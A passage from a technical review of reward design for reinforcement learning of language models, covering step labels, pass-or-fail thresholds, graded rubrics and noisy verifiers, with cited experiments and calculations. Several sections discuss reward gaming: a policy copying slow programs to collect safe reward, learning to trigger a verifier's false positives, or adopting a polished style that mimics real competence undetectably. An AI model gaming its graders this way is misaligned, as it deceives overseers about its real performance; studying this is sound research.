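The two-point gain came mostly from grade-school problems, and the lenient threshold scored slightly higher on Olympiad problems. Zhao and colleagues also drew between 32 and 128 continuations per step, which makes "at least one success" a much more lenient rule than it was for the Qwen team. Their pipeline then discards any solution in which a judge disagrees with even one label, which removes about half of the data. The remaining labels all match the judge's, so the threshold mainly determines which solutions are kept. Having the reward model reason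 and run code before scoring a step made a much larger difference than the choice of threshold. A model trained on the same data without this reasoning scored 60.0.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the completing model solves each problem from scratch and compared its step labels with human ones. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on problems the model rarely solved. For a strong Qwen model, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved.

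Their method collects training data only from problems that the completing model solves often enough, and it uses soft labels just before the predicted error, which is the first step with no successful continuations. Most steps keep the lenient hard label. For the last two steps before the predicted error, the label is the step's success rate divided by the model's success rate on the whole problem, up to a maximum of 1. If the model solves the problem 80% of the time and two of eight continuations from one of these steps succeed, the step's label is 0.31 instead of 1.

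On problems with human labels, this reduced the share of noisy data from 51.8% to 29.4% for a Qwen model and from 56.2% to 19.1% for a Llama model. Some of that reduction probably comes from leaving out hard problems. Ding and colleagues highlight a rise in F1 from 19.9, the score of the untrained base model acting as a judge, to 59.1. In a fairer comparison, where both cases used 100,000 samples and help from a stronger judge, the method raised F1 from 52.5 to 60.8. The model with an F1 of 59.1 still did poorly on hard problems, reporting errors in 52% of correct Olympiad solutions.

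### Correcting the count, or training on it directly

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, keep the cut at one success in eight but count a successful continuation as a failure if a language model judges that it explicitly corrects the step in question. In the binomial example, counting half of the recoveries from wrong steps as failures would reduce the share of wrong steps accepted from 57% to 34%. If the language model made no mistakes, this method would reject no additional correct steps, whereas a higher cut always rejects more of them.

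The labelling model's agreement with human labels rose only from 66.5% to 69.3%, but the average F1 of the reward model trained on its labels rose from 30.4 to 44.3. Xie and colleagues then retrained the reward model in three rounds. In each round, they replaced a label with the reward model's own score wherever the two differed by more than a threshold, which they lowered from 0.3 in the first round to 0.1 in the last. This raised F1 to 57.4. In one of their examples, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The original reward model scored that step 89 out of 100, and the final one scored it 36. Such relabelling can also reinforce the reward model's mistakes, so the initial labels need to be fairly accurate.

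A low count is ambiguous because it can come from a correct step on a hard problem or from a wrong step followed by a lucky recovery. Li and colleagues avoid many low counts by selecting solutions that contain both right and wrong steps and have reasonably high counts for their accepted steps. For InternVL2.5-8B, a tenth of the data chosen this way gave an F1 of 65.5, compared with 65.1 for the full dataset and 62.9 for a random tenth.

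*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group, removes the threshold from the labels altogether. It presents BetaPRM, which predicts a step's success rate and how certain that prediction is. The model is trained to assign a high probability to the observed count, such as 5 successes out of 16. Ordinary soft labels already train a model to predict the success rate. Cross-entropy on the ratio 5/16 differs from the binomial log-likelihood of 5 successes only by a constant and a scale factor, so BetaPRM's contribution is the estimate of certainty.

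That estimate helps in choosing among solutions. With 16 candidates per problem, BetaPRM picked the right answer more often than soft-label models did. Averaged over four benchmarks, the gain ranged from 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points across four base models. Its selection rule penalizes solutions with many uncertain steps, which requires a cut on uncertainty. BetaPRM detected wrong steps about as well as soft-label models did, and detection still requires a cut on the predicted success rate. Its F1 was 61.0 with InternVL2.5-8B and 62.9 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, below the 65.1 and 65.6 that the lenient hard cut achieved with the same base models.

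## Turning graded scores into pass or fail

When developers reward a whole response, they can train on its graded score or first convert the score to 1 or 0. This conversion, called binarization, makes the reward easy to interpret but removes every difference between responses on the same side of the threshold. Labelling a reasoning step right or wrong loses information in the same way, because it discards the success rate on which the label is based.

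### Training toward a single cut

A response with a score of 0.7 passes every cut below 0.7 and fails every cut above it. If someone drew the cut at random between 0 and 1, the response would pass 70% of the time. The same holds for a whole policy:

average score = share of responses that pass, averaged over all cuts from 0 to 1

Training on the graded score therefore raises a combination of all these pass rates, and binarization keeps only one of them.

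Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, measured what is lost when graded scores become pass or fail in an image task. A model draws a box around an object in a photograph, and its score is the area the box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a quarter of its width scores 0.6. A program computes the score from the known answer, so any loss comes from the threshold rather than from a judge's errors.

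They trained one model on the continuous score and two on pass-or-fail versions of it, then tested all three at several cuts. The table gives the approximate share of images on which each model's box passed:

| Training reward | Test at 0.5 | Test at 0.75 | Test at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the score is above 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 1 if the score is above 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Continuous score | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

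Each model trained with a pass-or-fail reward did as well as the one trained with a continuous reward up to its own threshold, but fell behind above it. Under the lower threshold, a box that scores 0.51 gets the same reward as one that scores 0.95, so training does not push the model to improve the first. Sampling more boxes per image during training did not close the gap.

Training with a threshold of 0.75 did not lower the result on the easier test, but training with 0.5 halved the result on the harder one. This favors the higher threshold when developers are unsure which standard will matter later, provided enough responses pass it to train on.

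The comparison flatters the continuous score somewhat, because that model used a method designed for it. The method, TailRL, splits one unit of credit at every possible cut among the responses that pass it. If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the best one is alone above 0.6 and receives 57% of all the credit. In proportion to its score, it would get 43%. GRPO and a similar method called RLOO did worse than TailRL on the same continuous score, even with 64 times as many attempts per image. On the 0.5 test, a pass-or-fail reward therefore probably beat a graded reward combined with GRPO. (The pass-or-fail models used MaxRL, which is what TailRL reduces to when rewards are 1 or 0.)

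Another set of results looks similar but cannot answer the question. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, trained a model to work out a user's taste in films by asking questions. It earned 1 if its final estimate was similar enough to the truth and 0 otherwise. They tried four cuts on the similarity, with a standard training method called PPO and with a version that ends a training conversation once it stops making progress:

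| Cut on similarity | PPO | PPO with early ending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.33 | 63.00 |
| 0.88 | 42.00 | 49.00 |
| 0.90 | 33.67 | 37.67 |
| 0.95 | 4.33 | 3.67 |

Very high cuts may make rewards too rare for the model to learn, as Zou and colleagues conclude, but they probably also tested each row's model at that row's cut. The untrained model scored 23.67 at a cut of 0.88, so a score of 4.33 on the same test would mean that training had made the model far worse. If the test cut rises with each row, the scores would fall even if all four models were equally good. Only comparisons within a row are safe, and the last row compares 13 successes with 11, each out of 300.

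### Groups in which nothing passes

Zou and colleagues' explanation does apply when a strict cut leaves GRPO with groups of identical rewards. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues give an extreme example in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about heart problems. Each question came with a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should include or avoid, and a judge marked each item as present or absent. A rubric might give points for advising someone with chest pain to call emergency services and subtract points for unsafe advice about medication.

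The researchers took 6,000 responses from training, in groups of six for each of 1,000 questions, and calculated the reward each response would have received under several rules. Under an all-or-nothing rule, only 21 responses would have received any reward, even though some of the others had about 90% of the available points. Those 21 responses could belong to at most 21 groups, so at least 979 groups would have produced no update. With partial credit, 62.2% of responses would have received some reward.

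Ahmadi and colleagues show that the all-or-nothing reward would have given almost no training signal, but they do not report training a model on it, so they do not show what a model would have learned from it. They did train models on four graded rewards, starting from 36.2% accuracy on a separate set of heart questions. Accuracy rose to 50.2% and 49.8% with two rewards of their own design, but only to 39.6% and 41.2% with two earlier designs, a weighted sum of the items and a single overall rating. All four rewards gave partial credit, so partial credit alone does not explain the larger gains.

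The researchers credit part of the difference to a bonus that multiplies the reward by a larger number when the rubric has more items. But all six responses in a group answer the same question, so they share the same multiplier, and GRPO removes it when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The bonus should therefore have had almost no effect on training. The better rewards also differed in how they weighted items and penalized bad content, and the study does not separate these effects. The two best models took about 10 seconds per answer and the two weaker ones about 6, so longer answers that cover more of the checklist may explain some of the difference.

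Partial credit also fails to help when it trains the policy toward something other than success. In another of Ramasubramanian and colleagues' experiments, a small model had to find the shortest path through a maze. Half of the reward was for getting closer to the exit and half for reaching it by a short route. One starting model found a shortest path in about 0.024% of attempts. If all mazes were equally hard, only about one in 260 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, so a pass-or-fail reward would rarely produce an update. The graded reward gave GRPO and RLOO plenty of score differences to learn from, but GRPO barely improved at finding shortest paths and RLOO never found any. TailRL, which gives rare high scores more weight, did learn with groups of 16 or more.

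### How many items make a pass

A pass mark falls between all-or-nothing grading and partial credit, requiring a response to meet a certain number of the items on a checklist. The number of items met is the score, and the pass mark is the threshold. The following calculations are the reference's own, and they assume a ten-item checklist and a policy that meets each item 70% of the time, independently of the others. The "lenient judge" in the table ticks every item that is met, but also 10% of those that are not.

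| Pass mark | Responses that truly pass | Groups of six with no signal | Passes from the lenient judge | Share of those passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 2.8% | 84% | 4.3% | 34% |
| 8 of 10 | 38% | 6% | 47% | 18% |
| 6 of 10 | 85% | 38% | 90% | 5% |

The middle pass mark gives GRPO the most training signal because it divides the responses most evenly, but the most informative pass mark rises as the policy improves. Once the policy meets each item 90% of the time, 65% of groups provide no signal at a pass mark of 8, compared with 8% at a pass mark of 10. A fixed pass mark is therefore useful only for part of training, and a developer who wants informative groups throughout has to raise it, an adjustment that partial credit doesn't require.

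The lenient judge ticks 7.3 items on average when 7.0 are met. This error barely changes the average score, but at a pass mark of 8 it raises the pass rate from 38% to 47%, because many responses fall just below the mark and one wrongly ticked item is enough to pass them. A developer who checks a judge's accuracy item by item can therefore badly underestimate its errors on the final decision. The all-or-nothing rule passes the fewest bad responses in total, but so few responses meet every item that a third of its passes are false.

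Wrongly marking met items as missing hurts the all-or-nothing rule most. If the judge does this to 5% of met items, a perfect response passes a ten-item checklist only 60% of the time and an 18-item checklist only 40% of the time. In the heart study, an item also counted as missing if the judge's output was still unreadable after several retries, so a technical fault could fail a perfect answer. With partial credit, the response would lose credit for only that item.

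Real checklist items are rarely independent, since a careful answer tends to meet most of them. Very high and very low counts are therefore more common than in the table, so the all-or-nothing rule would give a signal more often than the table shows.

A count also treats all items alike unless the developer weights them. An answer could meet 17 of 18 items and still omit the advice to call an ambulance. A clinician who reviewed 56 answers from the best model in the heart study judged 61% of them acceptable and found that 14% could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them. The model missed emergency referrals in five cases. A developer could instead require the essential items and give partial credit for the rest, which limits the hard cutoff to items where the payoffs justify one.

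### What a third grade reveals

In the localization task, the model trained with a threshold of 0.5 and the model trained on the continuous score passed the 0.5 test equally often, although one drew much better boxes. A developer who recorded only passes and failures would miss that difference. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) identifies the changes in a policy's scores that pass-or-fail grading hides, and shows that adding a third grade reveals some of them.

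Cole models each verdict as the result of comparing an unreported score with a fixed cut, τ. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the pass rate is

pass rate = Φ((μ − τ)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a point. Now suppose training stretches the scores around the cut, so that every score ends up 1.5 times as far from τ as before. Both μ − τ and σ grow by half, and the pass rate stays the same. No response crosses the cut, so each one keeps its old verdict. With several criteria, the verdicts also agree with one another as often as before. More data cannot help, because the two sets of verdicts are identical. Cole proves that, for normally distributed scores, a separate stretch or squeeze of each criterion is the only kind of change that leaves all the combinations of verdicts equally common.

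Adding a second threshold removes this freedom. In a hypothetical example, scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A criterion is fully met if its score is above 0.5, which counts as 1, partly met if the score is between −0.5 and 0.5, which counts as 0.5, and not met if the score is below −0.5, which counts as 0.

| Scores | Not met | Partly met | Fully met | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
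| Original | 31% | 38% | 31% | 0.50 |
| Stretched to 1.5 times the distance from 0.5 | 43% | 26% | 31% | 0.44 |
| Squeezed to two thirds of the distance from 0.5 | 16% | 53% | 31% | 0.57 |

If only "fully met" counts as a pass, all three rows have the same pass rate, but they differ in the other two grades. A developer can work out from the original shares that the two cuts lie one standard deviation apart. After the stretch, they appear to be only two thirds of a standard deviation apart, so if the cuts have not moved, the spread of the scores must have grown by half. A developer with two fixed cuts can therefore work out both the mean and the standard deviation, and so detect any stretch.

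To test this on real outputs, Cole trained a small Qwen model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on SciBench, a set of college science problems. A larger Qwen model graded each response on seven criteria, including soundness and presentation, and gave the middle grade about 17% of the time. Cole fitted the normal model to 8,192 early responses from each dataset, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 cases.

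For all 14 stretches, the pass-or-fail verdicts had exactly the same distribution before and after, as the theorem requires. With three grades, the two distributions differed by 2 to 11 percentage points, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any set of grades. A statistical test on 1,024 responses detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. This is a best case, because the test used the exact distributions, which a developer would have to estimate.

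Cole recommends having the judge grade each criterion as fully, partially or not met, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Under the normal model, a fourth or fifth grade reveals no further stretches. Each extra grade also adds a cutoff that has to stay fixed, and some grades may become too rare to measure. On one criterion, the judge already gave the middle grade only 7% of the time.

Where the extra grade sits matters more when scores are not normally distributed. Cole's middle grade lies below the pass mark, so it directly shows changes among failing responses, but changes among passing responses have to be inferred from the assumed shape of the distribution. In the localization task, an extra grade between 0.25 and 0.5 could easily miss the difference between a barely adequate box and an excellent one, whereas a grade starting at 0.75 would show it.

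### Where a third grade stops helping

The theorem assumes that the cuts do not move, but Cole found that they did. Some of the apparent movement comes from the policy's improvement, which the model can account for. After that correction, the largest remaining shift was 0.236 on MATH and 0.203 on SciBench, compared with 0.029 and 0.037 expected from sampling noise. If these figures are in standard deviations of the scores, as Cole's setup suggests, they are large enough to matter. In the invented example, moving only the lower cut by 0.236 would produce the same shares as stretching the scores by a factor of about 1.3, so a developer who saw the middle grade shrink could not tell whether the policy or the judge had changed. Cole therefore advises developers to monitor the cuts and recalibrate when they drift.

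It is also hard to tell real improvement from exploitation of the judge. Cole assumes that real improvement comes through one shared quality, which raises the scores on all criteria in fixed proportions. On MATH, this assumption predicted the changes in grades with an error of 0.119, compared with 0.322 for assuming no change. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations judged on four criteria, its error was 0.142, worse than the 0.106 for assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical tasks vary so much that the score on each criterion changes independently.

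The third-grade theorem does not depend on the shared quality, so this failure does not refute it. But Cole ran the stretch tests only on MATH and SciBench, where reference answers can already show whether a response is correct. Evidence is missing for open-ended advice, where developers rely on judges most.

Any finite grading scale misses changes within a grade. More seriously, even a continuous score cannot distinguish real improvement from a change that imitates it exactly. For example, a policy might adopt a confident, polished style that raises every criterion in the same proportions as real competence would. Cole constructed two cases on MATH, one in which the shared quality rose and one in which it fell while the scores received a matching artificial boost. Their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points, but each of the 2,187 possible combinations of three grades on seven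 criteria was equally common in both cases. Only outside evidence, such as known answers or an independent judge, could tell them apart.

Cole built the stretches and the perfect imitation on purpose, and ordinary training may never produce them. Ten runs that rewarded presentation and penalized soundness all changed the grades in ways that did not look like normal improvement. Four searches through existing responses found no change that was both harmful and invisible. The closest change raised the reward by 3.1 points and lowered accuracy by 4.4, short of the required five, and it left more visible traces than the search allowed.

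### When a pass-or-fail reward is safer

A graded reward can reinforce responses that are wrong. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare a correct and an incorrect answer to a math or programming problem. The model rated each answer −2, −1, 1 or 2. It earned 1 for rating the correct answer much higher than the incorrect one, 0.5 for rating it higher by a smaller margin, −1 for a tie or for rating it a little lower, and −2 for rating it much lower.

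If four responses earn rewards of −2, −2, −1 and −1, GRPO makes the last two more likely even though both are wrong, because they score above the group's average of −1.5. In a typical batch from early in training, 18% of responses were failures that GRPO reinforced in this way. This cannot happen when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, because a failing response never scores above its group's average.

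Garg and colleagues kept the graded reward but added a minimum standard for correctness. Their method, CoRPO, compares each reward with that standard or the group's average, whichever is higher. With the standard at 0, CoRPO makes all four responses in the example less likely, especially the worst two. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward would have learned nothing from that group. Once the average rises above the standard, CoRPO works like GRPO and favors the better of the correct responses.

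The benefit was modest. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts:

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programming | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Programming | Math | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Math | Math | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Math | Programming | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of problem it had trained on and slightly better on the other kind, although the improvement is too small to mean much. Reinforcing the better failures is not always a mistake, and it is most useful when small improvements in the score lead toward correct responses. In a maze, a path that ends nearer the exit may be a step toward a solution, but it is less clear that a wrong verdict stated less confidently is a step toward the right one.

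A graded reward can also train a model to settle for mediocre responses. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a model to rewrite slow programs so that they ran faster. An incorrect program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speed relative to the original, so copying the original reliably earned 1. At the start, 74.4% of attempts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was on average no faster than the original. The model trained with TailRL kept trying riskier rewrites, and the best of its 1,024 attempts ran on average 7.7 times as fast as the original.

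A pass-or-fail reward that required a program to beat the original would have removed the incentive to copy it. But very few programs would have passed at first. If the 2.1% success rate applied equally to every program, about 71% of groups of 16 would have contained no success and been wasted. Programs would also have received no extra reward for further gains once they were slightly faster than the original.

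Small differences in score can also be mostly noise, which GRPO magnifies. Suppose a slightly erratic judge gives four equally good responses scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, their advantages range from −1.34 to +1.34, the same as for scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Rounding the scores to three grades would usually give all four responses the same reward and produce no update. But if a cut fell at 0.815, rounding would turn the noise into a difference of a full grade. A coarse scale therefore protects training best when few responses score near its cuts, and a developer can check this by plotting the raw scores before choosing the cuts.

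## Noisy pass-or-fail verifiers in reinforcement learning

A pass-or-fail reward can protect training from small fluctuations in a score, but every mistake by the verifier gives a wrong response the full reward of 1 or a correct response 0. Unlike filtering, GRPO also pushes the policy away from responses that fail, so both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances distort the update.

### How errors change the advantage

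Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random mistakes do to GRPO. Their model follows a single prompt, which the policy answers correctly with probability π. The verifier accepts a fixed share H of correct responses and a fixed share F of incorrect ones, whatever else the responses contain. For a large group, the calculation has four steps:

1. The share of responses that pass is q = πH + (1 − π)F, so the standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
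2. A pass therefore has a GRPO advantage of (1 − q)/σ, and a failure has −q/σ.
3. A correct response passes with probability H, so its average advantage is (H − q)/σ. The average for an incorrect response is (F − q)/σ.
4. The gap between the two averages is (H − F)/σ, or J/σ, where J is Youden's index.

With its cut at 0.75, the invented reward model has a J of 0.55. On a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, it passes 28% of responses, so σ is 0.45 and the gap, J/σ, is about 1.2. With a perfect verifier, J would be 1 and σ would be 0.3, so the gap would be about 3.3.

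In the simplest case, with one kind of correct response and one kind of incorrect response, the gap determines how fast the policy improves:

rate of change of π = learning rate × (J/σ) × [π(1 − π)]²

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether correct responses become more or less common. When J is positive, they become more common. When J is zero, correct and incorrect responses pass equally often, the updates cancel on average, and the policy only drifts. When J is negative, incorrect responses pass more often than correct ones, so training makes incorrect responses more common. If the policy never solves a prompt, π is 0 and the prompt stays unsolved whatever J is.

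Rad and colleagues conclude that errors change the rate of learning but not its final outcome, as long as J stays positive. They estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. This estimate is exact only if the errors leave σ unchanged. With an H of 75% and an F of 25%, learning is half as fast as with a perfect verifier on a prompt that the policy solves half the time. On a prompt it solves 10% of the time, the false positives raise σ from 0.30 to 0.46, and learning is only a third as fast.

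The model also predicts which correct approaches become more common. Suppose a prompt has three correct approaches, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the correct responses. An approach's share grows only if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares, here 0.38, so the most common approach grows and the other two shrink. The shares of incorrect approaches even out instead. Correct responses would lose variety even with a perfect verifier, and random errors only slow the loss.

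### Experiments with artificial errors

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems in groups of eight. They checked each program with unit tests and then flipped some verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. The original model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

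The last two columns are the reference's own calculations. J/σ assumes a large group, but a group of eight often passes or fails as a whole and then produces no update. Averaging over all possible groups gives a corrected gap:

gap in small groups = J × (average standard deviation within a group) / σ²

| F | Correct programs rejected | J | Accuracy after training | J/σ at the start | Gap in groups of eight |
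|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | 2.99 | 2.26 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −0.20 | −0.19 |

Accuracy rose in every setting with a positive J, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. At a J of 0.3, the verifier that made only false negatives trained a better model than the one that made only false positives. Rad and colleagues relate this to how errors decline late in training, but their formulas predict the opposite result. In those formulas, the share of incorrect responses eventually falls as 1/t² without false negatives and only as 1/t with them, where t is the number of steps, so the verifier that made only false positives should have trained the better model.

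The gap at the start of training explains the result better. Most programs were wrong at first, so there were many false positives, which made σ large. J/σ alone would rate the verifier with a J of 0.7 and the one that made only false negatives as equal, although the first produced a gain of 5.8 points and the second 3.2. The corrected gap ranks them correctly because a verifier that rejects 70% of correct programs would leave 73% of groups without a pass. These calculations are rough because they treat all problems as equally hard.

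They don't explain the size of the collapse at −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write responses that exceed the length limit. These earn 0 even if they were progressing toward a correct answer, which lowers J further.

### The best cut for learning speed

At a given base rate, learning is fastest at the threshold with the largest gap in advantage. This follows from the formulas above, but the derivation and the numbers here are this report's own.

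When rewards are mean-centred but not divided by σ, as in Dr. GRPO, the gap is J. Raising the cut lowers both H and F, and J peaks where the two fall equally fast. Whatever the base rate, this happens at the score that is equally common among acceptable and unacceptable responses, which for the invented reward model is the midpoint, 0.75.

GRPO's division by σ brings the base rate back in, because σ depends on how many responses pass. The table compares the resulting cuts with the cut that makes the fewest errors:

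| Base rate | Fewest errors | Largest J | Largest J/σ | Largest gap in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.21 | 0.75 | about 1.5 | about 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | −0.71 | 0.75 | about 0 | about 0.5 |

The best threshold under GRPO falls as the policy improves. If one response in a group of eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure gets only −0.38. Because that pass has a large effect, the threshold should be high to make passes reliable. If seven pass, the single failure gets −2.65, so the threshold should be low to make failures reliable.

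J/σ also matters to a developer who doesn't divide by σ. At a fixed base rate, it is proportional to the correlation between the verdict and the truth, so it measures how large the useful part of an update is relative to the random variation in the rewards. Leaving out the division changes the size of the steps on different prompts but doesn't make the verdicts on any one prompt more informative.

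As noted earlier, the cut that minimizes errors can leave GRPO with too little signal when good responses are rare. The table shows how much it costs at a base rate of 10%:

| Cut | J | J/σ | Gap in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.53 | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| 2.21 | 0.23 | 1.21 | 0.57 |

A cut of 2.21 would do little harm in a large group, but in groups of eight it halves the gap because so many groups contain no pass. The midpoint does almost as well as the best cut at this base rate and, by symmetry, at 90%. A developer who uses small groups and doesn't know each prompt's base rate therefore loses little by maximizing J.

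This standard differs from the payoffs that determine a threshold for filtering or safety. It measures only how quickly correct responses become more common, and it treats every incorrect response as equally harmful. It also assumes that errors are random, but a policy can learn to produce whatever triggers a systematic false positive.

### Error rates of real verifiers

Verifiers differ in the kind of errors they make as well as how many. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and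 colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the reference answer is 1/3.

Small configuration details can greatly change how many correct answers a math checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct but rewritten answers. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong code, since a short list of tests can miss a bug. Language model judges also tend to accept too much, but some reward models are very strict.

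Three measured verifiers show how these differences could affect training. The rule-based checker and the lenient judge come from Cai and colleagues, whose error rates on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report. The strict reward model is AceMath-7B-RM, which El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measured on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The gaps are the reference's own calculations:

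| Verifier | F | H | J | J/σ at 10% | J/σ at 90% | Groups of eight, 10% | Groups of eight, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 89.6% | 0.90 | 3.14 | 2.27 | 2.11 | 1.90 |
| Strict reward model | 2.0% | 60.8% | 0.59 | 2.18 | 1.18 | 1.40 | 1.09 |
| Lenient judge | 33.6% | 83.8% | 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

When 10% of responses are correct, J/σ for the strict model is more than twice that for the lenient judge. When 90% are correct, the judge is slightly ahead because the strict model fails so many correct responses. Both leads shrink in groups of eight. At 10%, the strict model rejects every response in about 52% of groups, compared with 2% for the judge, and its lead falls to about one and a half times the judge's value. At 90%, the judge passes every response in 15% of groups and loses its small lead.

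The strict model also appears to separate correct from incorrect responses better than the judge does. Under the equal-spread normal model, its rates imply a d′ of about 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the judge. El Mansouri and colleagues used a threshold to turn the strict model's continuous scores into 1 or 0, and a lower threshold could accept about 97% of correct responses at the judge's F of 34%. At a base rate of 90%, that change would raise the strict model's J/σ from 1.2 to 2.2 and its gap in groups of eight from 1.1 to about 1.5. A developer who compared the two verifiers at their existing thresholds might choose the judge late in training, even though lowering the strict model's threshold would be better.

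These comparisons mix two datasets. The strict model's F of 2% may also be too low, because El Mansouri and colleagues created incorrect answers with known labels by changing the numbers in correct ones. A policy's own mistakes may be more plausible and harder to catch.

Their training results suggest that something like this happened. They also trained with a second reward model, which had an F of 21.6% and an H of 67.6% on the same test, for a J of 0.46. The strict model had the higher J and J/σ, so it should have produced better policies. But with mean-centred rewards, Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% accuracy with the strict model and 64.0% with the other. Qwen3-0.6B also did worse with the strict model, by 1.7 points with mean-centred rewards and 4.1 points with GRPO. Error rates from artificial mistakes are therefore a weak basis for choosing a verifier. A developer should measure H and F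 on labelled responses from the policy itself.

### Whether errors only slow training down

The claim that noise affects only the rate of learning assumes that training can continue for as long as necessary and that nothing limits how far the policy can move. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the original model. Training then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. Verifier errors weaken the effect of the reward, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this for GRPO, and Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add the penalty to their own model.

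El Mansouri and colleagues also flipped correct verdicts at random while training several models with mean-centred rewards and a KL penalty. The same J had very different effects on different models:

| Model and test | No errors | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
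| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

At a J of 0.3, one model lost 27 points and another lost almost none, so J alone cannot predict how many points a model will lose. Some of the loss may come from the training setup, which did not limit how far a single update could change the policy. Gupta and Joshi note that adding such a limit in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

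*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found more tolerance of reversed rewards in training for reasoning. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without reversals. This reversal rate corresponds to an average J of only 0.2. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its improvement.

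*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computing power can close the gap, using two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. The researchers added false positives and false negatives and increased the number of responses per prompt. The loss in accuracy persisted even after a large increase. This counts against relying on extra sampling to make up for a poor verifier, but it does not fully test the theory. Sampling more responses per prompt makes the estimate of each update more precise, whereas the theory's main prediction concerns the number of updates.

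El Mansouri and colleagues propose correcting the rewards instead. They estimate H and F, then replace each reward r with (r − F)/J, whose average equals the true reward. Subtracting the group's mean during training removes F, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 1.7 for the strict reward model. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty but cannot identify which verdicts were wrong. With mean-centred rewards, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. A developer might get a similar gain by weakening the penalty.

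El Mansouri and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO cancels this multiplication, and they add an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. That version raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points with the two reward models. But they also ran the version in which the multiplication should cancel, and its results differed from ordinary GRPO by −3.7 and +0.8 points. Differences of that size between equivalent methods suggest that chance could account for the gains.

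### Errors that affect a whole group

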